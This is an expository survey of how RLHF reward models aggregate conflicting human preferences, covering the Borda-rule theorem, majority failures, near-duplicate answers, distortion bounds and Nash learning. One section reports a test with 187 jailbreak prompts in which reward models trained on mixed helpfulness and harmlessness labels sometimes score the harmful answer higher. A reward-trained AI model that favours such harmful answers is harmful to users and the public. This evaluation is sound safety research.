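The food charity and the Habermas machine each used a deliberately chosen voting rule. Developers who train chatbots on human judgments also combine the preferences of people who disagree, but usually without choosing a voting rule. They fit a single score for each answer to everybody's judgments at once. Under idealised conditions, the standard way of fitting these scores ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda rule.

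### Training a language model on comparisons

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. People called annotators see a prompt and two answers to it, and choose the answer they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score.
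3. They train a language model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If answer *y* has score r(*y*), the chance that an annotator prefers *y* to *z* is

σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) is the logistic function.

With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent.

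Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the sum, over all comparisons, of

log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner))).

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. When two annotators disagree about the same pair, no scores can make both terms small, so the fitted scores are a compromise between them.

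Annotators sometimes rank several answers at once, and developers often split such a ranking into pairs. The ranking ABC becomes the comparisons A over B, A over C, and B over C. A ranking of *k* answers gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons. A Borda total counts pairwise wins, so if annotators rank all the answers, each answer's number of wins in the training data is its Borda total.

### The theorem and its proof

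Take a single prompt. Let P(*y*, *z*) be the share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*, and let D(*y*) be the probability that *y* comes up when an answer is picked for comparison. The Borda score of *y* is the average share of annotators who prefer it to an answer picked in this way:

Borda(*y*) = the sum of D(*z*) × P(*y*, *z*) over all answers *z*.

An answer compared with itself counts as half a win. The theorem has four conditions:

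- The developers know P(*y*, *z*) for every pair, as they would after unlimited comparisons.
- Each answer can have any score, whatever scores the others have.
- Both answers in a comparison come independently from the same known distribution D, which gives every answer some chance of being picked.
- Some set of finite scores minimises the loss. This fails only if some group of answers beats all the others every time, because raising that group's scores then always reduces the loss.

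Under these conditions, r(*y*) is greater than r(*z*) exactly when Borda(*y*) is greater than Borda(*z*).

The proof looks at what happens to the loss when one score changes. Let *s* = σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)) be the model's predicted probability that *y* beats *z*. The average loss from this pair is

−P(*y*, *z*) log *s* − (1 − P(*y*, *z*)) log(1 − *s*).

As r(*y*) rises, *s* rises at the rate *s*(1 − *s*). The loss therefore changes at the rate

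−P(*y*, *z*)(1 − *s*) + (1 − P(*y*, *z*))*s* = *s* − P(*y*, *z*),

which is the difference between the predicted and the actual share. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out over all the answers that *y* meets, so

Borda(*y*) = the sum of D(*z*) × σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)) over all answers *z*.

Replacing r(*y*) on the right-hand side with a variable *t* gives a function f(*t*) that is the same for every answer. This function increases with *t* because each term does. Since Borda(*y*) = f(r(*y*)), a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward.

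The proof holds even if the annotators don't behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but it depends on the logistic function. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which Noothigattu and colleagues used for the driverless car, the weight on each difference depends on how far apart the two scores are, so the fitted order may differ from the Borda order.

Real reward models do not meet the theorem's conditions. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists several ways RLHF differs from an election. The possible answers are unlimited, each annotator compares only a few of them, and the annotators may not represent the population. The reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. Training a neural network cannot set each score independently, because changing the parameters to correct one score changes others too. The theorem describes how the loss function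 combines conflicting choices when data and model capacity are unlimited, so it does not guarantee that any particular reward model follows Borda.

### From chess tournaments to chatbots

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928, originally to rate chess players, in a paper later translated as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001). In a balanced tournament, where every pair plays equally often, organisers can rank players by games won. Zermelo wanted a method that also worked when some pairs had played more games than others. His method gives the same order as counting wins when the tournament is balanced, which is the theorem with games in place of annotators' choices.

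Glickman writes in *Introductory note to 1928* that researchers then did little work on paired comparisons for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023).

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for Borda(*y*) to Zermelo, then through Bradley and Terry and three later authors, all of whom assumed that the results followed the model. They credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the theorem above. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, then proved it for RLHF, with all pairs equally likely. They added a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a finite minimum exists.

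They were interested in what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) cite the link to Borda as the most notable case of a training objective that acts as a voting rule without its designers intending it.

### A majority's choice that comes second

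Suppose 55 per cent of annotators rank three answers ABC, the other 45 per cent rank them BCA, and all pairs are equally likely to be compared. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so it is the Condorcet winner. But the reward model puts B first, because B is preferred to A by 45 per cent of annotators and to C by all of them, an average of 72.5 per cent. The average is 55 per cent for A and 22.5 per cent for C.

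Minimising the loss gives scores of 0.68 for B, 0.15 for A and −0.84 for C.

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 37% |
| A preferred to C | 55% | 73% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets every pair wrong, but its errors cancel out for each answer. For A, the predictions of 37 and 73 per cent average 55 per cent, which matches A's true average. A developer who used the model to predict a vote between A and B would expect B to win easily, although most annotators prefer A.

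The last training step can turn B's modest lead into a large one. In the ideal case, the trained language model gives an answer with probability proportional to

(its probability before this training) × exp(β × its reward),

where β is larger when the penalty for change is weaker. If the three answers start out equally likely, β = 1 leads to B 55 per cent of the time, A 33 per cent and C 12 per cent. With β = 5, B appears 93 per cent of the time and A 7 per cent.

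### Compromise or majority

B is arguably a good compromise, because no annotator ranks it last, while 45 per cent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and mention the standard criticism that this rewards blandness.

Another argument for B is strength of preference. The 55 per cent who prefer A to B rank them next to each other, but the 45 per cent who prefer B rank A two places lower. If each place counts equally, the minority's preference has a total weight of 0.45 × 2 = 0.90, against 0.55 for the majority's. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that a voting rule should be allowed to take strength of preference into account. He relaxes the usual requirement that the collective order of two options depend only on how voters rank those two, and shows that Borda is the only rule that satisfies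 the relaxed version and several other axioms.

The case for A is that most people prefer it to either alternative. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give a similar example in which two people rank colours in the order red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, although three of the five people like blue best. They argue that a language model should return blue, and that green should not affect the choice between red and blue. In the example with A and B, C also changes the winner. Everybody thinks C is worse than B, yet without C the reward model would put A first. The argument from intensity also depends on C, since it is the only answer that the minority places between B and A. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* defends majority rule against the mathematician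 Donald Saari's case for Borda.

The distance between two options in a ranking can be a poor measure of how much more people value one than the other. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 per cent of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option B is worth 3 to 90 per cent of people and 1 to the rest, and option C is worth 2 to everyone. A beats both B and C by majority and has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C. The reward model still ranks B first, because B's average share of the vote in pairwise contests is 0.65, against 0.60 for A.

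A majority's choice can also fail to reflect how strongly people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the chatbot has only two possible answers, one that mentions the grants and one that doesn't, Borda and majority rule both choose the one that doesn't, even though the information matters a great deal to the students who need it.

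We cannot tell from pairwise choices alone how much people care. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest. The second answer is better on average. If it were worth 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse on average, but the annotators would still split evenly. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a case in which the reward model still ranks answers by average value. This holds, except for some unusual distributions, when people's deviations from the average are independent between answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because opinions vary much more about one answer than about the other.

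### The reward model as an expected-score rule

P(*y*, *z*) is also the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers *y* to *z*. Ranking answers by average pairwise share, as the reward model does, therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their expected Borda score from one random annotator. This annotator can be treated as a single voter with an uncertain ballot, which is ABC with probability 0.55 and BCA with probability 0.45. The expected scores are 1.45 for B, 1.10 for A and 0.45 for C.

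In an election with only this voter, B is the expected-score winner and A is the most probable winner, with probability 0.55. If the whole population votes under the Borda rule, B wins with certainty. The argument from pooled ballots is more convincing here than for a single voter's unrecorded ranking, because the fractions now represent real people who disagree.

Since the reward model ranks answers by Borda score, annotators can also gain by misreporting. If the 55 per cent report the ranking ACB, the average shares become 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this a vulnerability of RLHF. Dai and Fleisig consider it less pressing when there are very many possible answers and the outcome is a set of scores instead of a single winner.

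### Taking a majority vote on each pair

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects ask several annotators about the same pair, keep only the majority's choice, and treat the minority's answers as noise. This rounds every share above one half to 1 and every share below it to 0. An answer's average share is then the proportion of majority contests it wins, so the reward model ranks answers by Copeland score instead of Borda score.

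In the example, A now always beats B and C, and B always beats C, so the average shares are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. No finite scores minimise the loss. With a small penalty on large scores, the reward model ranks the answers A, B, C, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning has changed the winner.

The vote has this effect only if enough people vote on each pair. Suppose many separate panels of three annotators vote on each pair. A then beats B in only 57 per cent of the votes, because the majority in a small panel often differs from the majority in the population. B still comes first, with an average share of 0.71 against 0.57 for A. A overtakes B only if the panels have at least 19 members. If only one annotator judges each pair, there is no majority to take, and the reward model still ranks answers by Borda score.

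### Annotators with different aims

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. The others were worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the other half, so their average value was still their number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than the average values. Half the people rank the option at 0.9 near the bottom, so it has the same Borda score as the option at 0.4.

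They then studied a real conflict of aims in HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's dataset of paired chatbot answers. For half the pairs, annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the aim behind each choice, but it could predict the aim from the prompt, because most prompts in the second half were attempts to provoke harmful answers. To prevent this, Siththaranjan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite aim. When they gave GPT-3.5 the same aim as the human annotators, its choices matched theirs 63 per cent of the time.

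All the reward models started from Llama-2-7B, a small language model released by Meta in 2023. The test used 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful answer, and the jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher. A second test measured how often the model gave the higher score to whichever of two answers human annotators had judged more helpful.

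| Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in a jailbreak, because the harmful answer is usually the one that does what the user asked. The model trained on both aims preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. This shows that combining aims in one score can be dangerous, but it doesn't test the Borda theorem, because any rule that reduces both aims to one score has to trade them off.

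### Learning a distribution of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the model produces a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the predicted chance that *y* beats *z* is

Φ((μ(*y*) − μ(*z*)) / √(s(*y*)² + s(*z*)²)),

where Φ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below the given number. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In both, a wide spread is meant to show that an answer's value depends on something the model cannot see.

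To measure this for a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of total variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than the spread within each answer's distribution. For the version with a mean and a standard deviation, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels and 0.77 on harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when the two were mixed. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three sets of labels. Both versions therefore detected the mixture without any information that the labels were mixed.

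The spread can also make the reward model more cautious if a developer ranks answers by a very low percentile of each answer's score distribution, such as the 1st, instead of by the mean. This penalises answers that are good for one aim and bad for the other. All the models below were trained on both sets of labels.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
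| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, ranked by the low score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, ranked by the low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that learned a distribution did worse than the single score until Siththaranjan and colleagues switched to the low score. The first version then scored the harmful answer higher for 38 prompts, compared with 47 for the single score, a difference that could be due to chance. The second reduced the number to 25, but its accuracy was two percentage points lower than the single score's. The researchers tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained with them. Developers who know the aim behind each label can also train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the method is most useful when nobody has recorded the aims.

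### Later findings and current use

Theoretical work since these 2023 experiments has clarified how much such data can show about disagreement. Halpern and colleagues summarise 2026 results by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues and by Luise Ge and colleagues, for people whose preferences depend linearly on known features of the answers. If each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers can produce the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out how preferences are distributed. In a related model, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that asking for the best of three answers also provides nearly all the information needed.

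The first result suggests a limit to distributional preference learning, which does not use information about who made each comparison. When two answers have the same mean, its formula predicts an even split regardless of their standard deviations. So the model can learn the spread only from comparisons with other answers, and only as far as its assumptions about the shape of the distributions are right.

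Halpern and colleagues also describe a 2025 method, developed by four of them, that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed shares. In the example, giving weight 0.55 to a model that ranks the answers ABC and 0.45 to one that ranks them BCA would reproduce every share exactly. The developer still has to decide which answer a user sees. The system could show several answers, let users choose a model that suits them, or pick a model at random.

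Researchers still treat pairwise reward models as the standard method. In 2025, Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who all have ties to Google DeepMind, called RLHF the de facto standard, and in June 2026 Halpern and colleagues described the Bradley–Terry model as widely used. But the training methods that the 2026 survey cites as standard come from papers published between 2017 and 2022, so it is weaker evidence of what laboratories do now. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It minimises the same loss, with a score calculated from the language model's probabilities, so the theorem applies to that score under the same conditions. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, developers can reward correct answers directly, without a model of human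 preferences. It is therefore uncertain how much of a current chatbot's behaviour comes from pairwise reward models.

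## Objections to Borda-like reward models, and the rules proposed instead

When 55 per cent of annotators rank three answers ABC and the rest rank them BCA, the reward model puts B first, provided that all pairs are equally likely to come up. Developers rarely have such an even pool of answers, and the make-up of the pool can change the winner. As before, let D(A), D(B) and D(C) be the shares of the pool, and count an answer compared with itself as half a win. Then

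Borda(A) = 0.5 × D(A) + 0.55 × D(B) + 0.55 × D(C)

Borda(B) = 0.45 × D(A) + 0.5 × D(B) + 1 × D(C).

The shares add up to 1, so subtracting the first line from the second gives

Borda(B) − Borda(A) = 0.45 × D(C) − 0.05 × (D(A) + D(B)) = 0.5 × D(C) − 0.05.

The reward model therefore prefers B to A only if C makes up more than a tenth of the pool. C affects the result only because it is the alternative that B beats easily.

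### Near-duplicate answers

How often C appears usually depends on the language model that writes the answers, and annotators have no control over it. Such models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the pool contains ten wordings of A, ten of B and one of C, and annotators are indifferent between wordings. C's share is 1/21, so A comes first. With two more wordings of C, its share rises to 3/23, or 13 per cent, and B comes first, although the annotators have expressed no new opinion.

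Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the outcome. The Borda rule lacks this property. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend the idea to nearly identical answers. They require that adding a near-copy of an answer leave all existing scores almost unchanged, and that the copy get almost the same score as the original. They prove that the usual way of fitting a reward model fails this requirement.

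Their remedy gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. Each answer becomes a point in a space, for example through an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. The loss then multiplies each comparison's term by the weights of its two answers.

In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer's weight falls to 0.025 and its copy has a weight of 0.395, so their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original's 0.375.

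The weighted loss ranks answers by a weighted Borda score, in which the weights replace the shares of the pool. In the population with A, B and C, the reward model now prefers B to A if the wordings of C together cover more than a tenth of the space. The share they cover depends on the measure of similarity and hardly changes when more wordings of C are added. If the space is a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 1, then C covers a quarter of the line and B comes first. If another embedding places B at 0.9, C covers only a twentieth and A comes first. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that developers no longer have to find duplicates, but they have to specify when two answers count as close. The guarantee also assumes that people's opinions change gradually from one point to the next, but inserting "not" into an answer may barely move its embedding and still reverse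 what people think of it.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the ordinary loss, adding near-copies to the data changed which descriptions had the highest average reward, from those about romance to those about art. With the weighted loss, the averages stayed roughly the same. The researchers designed this case to show the problem, and they say it does not indicate how common the problem is in practice.

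### Few comparisons and shared parameters

The Borda theorem assumes that developers know what share of all annotators would prefer each answer in every pair. In practice, a language model often writes two new answers for each comparison, so each answer appears only once. If every answer could have its own score, these comparisons would provide almost no information about how the answers rank overall. With a small penalty on large scores, all the winners would get one score and all the losers another.

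Reward models can rank such answers because they calculate scores from features that many answers share. This also lets them score new answers. But if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the Borda rule always gives the preferred candidate a higher score, while a reward model with shared parameters can give it a lower one.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Developers can build one by taking a language model's embedding of each answer and fitting only the weights. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses.

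This small example is based on a construction in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Each answer has a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. Two thirds of the annotators always choose the more helpful answer, and one third always choose the less harmful one. The pool contains P, Q, R and P′, where P′ is a slightly improved version of P. The last column gives each answer's reward, relative to P, from the linear model that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss.

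| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| P′ | 1.01 | 6.01 | −0.01 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 0.46 |
| R | 4 | 1 | 0.87 |

All annotators prefer P′ to P, but P has the higher reward. The fitted weights are −0.56 for helpfulness and −0.51 for harmlessness, so the model penalises both qualities the annotators want.

Apart from P and P′, more helpful answers in this pool are always more harmful. The model can therefore put R above Q and Q above P either by rewarding helpfulness or by penalising harmlessness. The sizes of the gaps decide which it does. The loss is smallest when R's lead over Q is slightly smaller than Q's lead over P (0.41 against 0.46). R is 2 points more helpful and 3 points less harmless than Q, while Q is 1 point more helpful and 2 points less harmless than P. With these differences, R's lead can be the smaller one only if the weights on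 both qualities are negative. The model then ranks P and P′ in the wrong order, but they are so similar that the pair adds only 0.698 to the loss, compared with 0.693 for a tie.

The reward model ranks P and P′ correctly once P′ is better by more than about 0.04 points on each score, but the same weights can cause larger errors on answers outside the pool. A new answer as helpful as R and as harmless as P would get a reward of −1.67, far below all the others, although no annotator would prefer P, Q or R to it.

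Ge and colleagues used six answers in their proof, three originals and a near-copy of each. Hollender and Kraiczy show that four are enough. With two features and three answers that don't lie on a line, a linear model can produce any gaps required, so the problem cannot arise. They also show that one annotator can be enough if the size of the weights is limited. Fitting the large and common differences then takes all the weight the limit allows, and a small difference in another direction can come out reversed.

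Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, including when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. For a polynomial of degree *d*, their construction uses *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They place the answers so that the function in the class that best fits the disputed pairs is a simple one with the wrong order, and no other function fits as well. The more flexible the model, the more answers it takes to rule out the alternatives. If a model is flexible enough to give each answer in a set its own score, the Borda guarantee holds again for that set. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often large reward models contradict a unanimous preference.

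Unanimity is rare among many annotators, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply their result mainly to systems in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. In these systems, a failure means that one answer can be better than another on every principle and still get a lower reward.

One possible remedy is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear model respects unanimity if the differences between compared answers are equally large and spread evenly over all directions. The pool of P, Q and R is far from meeting this condition, because almost all its comparisons are between an answer that is better on one quality and an answer that is better on the other.

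Another remedy is to change the rule. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority results must sometimes violate unanimity, so taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting, as many projects do, is not enough. Their own rule is restricted to linear rewards that respect all unanimous preferences. It gives first place to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that such a reward can put first, then fills each later place in the same way. The number of small optimisation problems to solve grows with the square of the number of answers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm for linear rewards. On synthetic and real data, this algorithm violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model did. How to run it efficiently with many answers is still an open question.

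### How much average utility can be lost

Even a reward model that follows the Borda rule exactly can choose an answer that serves people badly, because a comparison doesn't record how much the annotator cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They assume that each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and that a user prefers *x* to *y* with probability

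σ(*b* × (utility of *x* − utility of *y*)),

where σ is the logistic function and *b* measures how sharply choices track utility. The distortion of a method is the worst case, over all populations, of

(the highest average utility that any answer could give) / (the average utility that the method achieves).

A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less than

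*k* = (*b*/2) × (1 + e^(−*b*)) / (1 − e^(−*b*)),

which is close to *b*/2 unless *b* is small. This holds even with unlimited data. For reward learning that ends up choosing the Borda winner, the distortion is at most *k*², or about *b*²/4, and for large *b* it is at least about *b*.

| *b* | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower limit for any method | Upper limit for Borda |
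|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as people choose more consistently because, under this model, only the inconsistency of their choices contains information about how strongly they feel. Users who always choose the better answer look the same whether they care a little or a lot.

An example with *b* = 5 and many possible answers shows where the lower limit comes from. For 20 per cent of users, answer X is worth 1 and every other answer is worth nothing. For the other 80 per cent, X is worth nothing and every other answer is worth 0.1. The first group prefers X to any other answer 99.3 per cent of the time, and the second group 37.8 per cent of the time. Overall, X wins about 50 per cent of its comparisons, as does every other answer (the split is exact if the first group is about 19.9 per cent of users).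 Nothing in the data distinguishes X from the rest, so a method can do no better than guess, and it will usually choose an answer with an average utility of 0.08. X has an average utility of 0.20, 2.5 times as much.

The proofs of the upper bounds compare the logistic curve with straight lines. If one answer wins at least half its comparisons against another, its average utility is at least 1/*k* of the other's. The Borda winner is only guaranteed to do well against the pool as a whole, so the proof compares the winner with the pool, then the pool with the best answer. Each step loses a factor of *k*, so the bound is *k*².

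These limits for Borda apply only if the language model is free to move to the answer with the highest reward. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with *b*. Suppose *b* = 10 and there are three answers, X, Y and Z. Two users in 10,000 give Y a utility of 1 and the other answers 0. For everyone else, Z is worth 1, X is worth 0.1 and Y is worth 0. If nearly all comparisons are with Z, the rewards of X and Y depend mainly on how often each beats Z. Y beats Z in 0.0245 per cent of comparisons, because of its two supporters, and X in 0.0223 per cent, so Y gets the higher reward. If the starting model almost never produces Z, limited training can only shift it between X and Y, and it shifts towards Y, whose average utility is 0.0002, instead of X, whose average is 0.1.

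This case depends on a pool that is very different from what the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the pool matches the model's output. If developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of independently, the distortion has no upper limit. They note that this matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting the same model to users' choices, because it shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

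### An answer that is nobody's favourite

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that the problem doesn't depend on disagreement between people. In their model, the voters are questions, and the candidates are strategies that a language model has already learned for answering them. A question counts as preferring whichever strategy gives it the better answer. In a simple example, the language model cannot tell three questions apart and has to use the same strategy for all of them. The utilities below are one instance of this example.

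| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Borda total | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy K | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Strategy L | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Strategy M | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |

M ranks second on every question, only slightly behind the best strategy. The Borda rule chooses K, and so would a majority vote. Borda rewards only compromises that rank well, despite its reputation for favouring compromises in general, and the rankings don't show how close M is to the best strategy.

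Zhao and colleagues prove that every method based on noiseless comparisons has this weakness. In the worst case, the loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, provided there are many more questions than strategies or ways of telling the questions apart. They suggest that careful reasoning is a strategy like M. A language model that checks and corrects its own work makes fewer mistakes overall, but on a question it would have got right anyway, checking only makes the answer longer. To test this, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, one of which went back over earlier steps. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as annotator, preferred the more direct answer in a large majority of cases. This supports the first half of the argument, that annotators penalise unnecessary checking. The test did not measure accuracy, because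 both answers were always correct, and it involved no human annotators.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A different response to these objections is to give up the single score. A maximal lottery is a mix of answers, with a probability for each, that no other mix beats on average. Write M(*x*, *y*) for the share of people who prefer *x* to *y* minus the share who prefer *y* to *x*. A mix *p* is a maximal lottery if, against every answer *y*,

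the sum of *p*(*x*) × M(*x*, *y*) over all answers *x* is at least zero.

It is enough to check single answers, because a mix can only beat *p* if one of the answers in it does.

In the population with 55 per cent ABC and 45 per cent BCA, A beats both B and C by a margin of 0.10. Putting all the weight on A therefore satisfies the condition, and no other mix does, since A would beat it. A Condorcet winner always gets all the weight for the same reason. The composition of the pool no longer affects the result, whether C makes up 1 per cent of it or 90 per cent, because the condition applies to each opponent separately and doesn't average over them.

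Mixing is necessary when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank the answers ABC, 35 per cent BCA and 25 per cent CAB. Then A beats B by 65 to 35 (a margin of 0.3), B beats C by 75 to 25 (0.5), and C beats A by 60 to 40 (0.2). In a three-way cycle, each answer's weight in the mix is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 0.5, B gets 0.2 and C gets 0.3. Against A, for example, this mix loses 0.2 × 0.3 through B and gains 0.3 × 0.2 through C, so it ties with A.

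With equal sampling, the reward model would rank B first here, with an average share of 0.55 against 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C. The lottery instead gives B the least weight. B's high Borda score comes from its large win over C. In the lottery, that win mainly helps A by making C less of a threat to it.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, without giving either one a score. They then look for a language model whose answers are preferred at least half the time to those of any rival model. Since nobody can list all possible answers, they train the language model through self-play, comparing its answers with those of versions of itself. As in ordinary training, they usually penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point.

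Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is at most *k*, the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. This holds for every starting model, every limit on how far training may move it, and every way of choosing pairs. Training produces a language model that wins at least half the time against every alternative within the limit. One of those alternatives has the highest average utility, and winning against it at least half the time implies that the trained model's average utility is at least 1/*k* as high. Nash learning makes this comparison directly, rather than through the pool as reward learning must.

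Nash learning also has drawbacks. In the first population, it gives everyone answer A, although 45 per cent of people rank it last. It doesn't help with strategy M either, because K beats M on two of the three questions. When there is a cycle, people who ask the same question get different answers at random, which may be welcome for a poem but less so for medical advice. Training is also more complicated, because Nash learning has to compare each new answer with those of an opponent that keeps changing, whereas a reward model can score an answer in isolation.

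Exact copies of an answer do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are to the original. If 50.1 per cent of people prefer a reworded version of A to the original, and the new version does as well against B and C, all the weight moves to the new version. Users would hardly notice, because the answer is the same in substance. But a rule that is robust in the sense of Procaccia and colleagues would not react so strongly to a change of wording.

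The guarantee is a theorem about ideal training on one prompt at a time. It assumes that a single value of *b* describes everyone and that the trained model can produce any mix of answers. Halpern and colleagues list several training methods that follow the self-play scheme, but their survey reports no results from language models trained with them, so it doesn't show whether users would find the answers better.

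### Asking each person for more

All the methods so far use one choice between two answers from each person. Asking each person for more information is a separate remedy that developers can combine with any rule. The lower limit *k* applies to every method only when each person makes one comparison. With two or more, a method can use the connection between the same person's choices.

In the population where 20 per cent of users value only X, suppose each user compares X with two other answers and makes each choice independently. About 31 per cent of users prefer X both times, and 31 per cent reject it both times. For any other answer, both figures would be 25 per cent, so X stands out as divisive. A third comparison is needed to tell which side feels more strongly. With three, 24 per cent of users choose X every time and only 19 per cent reject it every time, because the stronger feelings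 of X's supporters make their choices more consistent.

The earlier results showing that two comparisons per person are enough rely on additional assumptions about how preferences depend on the answers' features. Once developers know how preferences are distributed, they can also aim for something other than the highest average. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but developers who care about the worse-off group would choose the first.

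The extra information helps only if the rule uses it. Gölz and colleagues show that, however many comparisons each user makes, the limit still applies to any rule that gives little weight to an answer that loses to every other by majority. Borda and maximal lotteries are both such rules. If X narrowly lost to every other answer, neither would select it, although it has the highest average utility.

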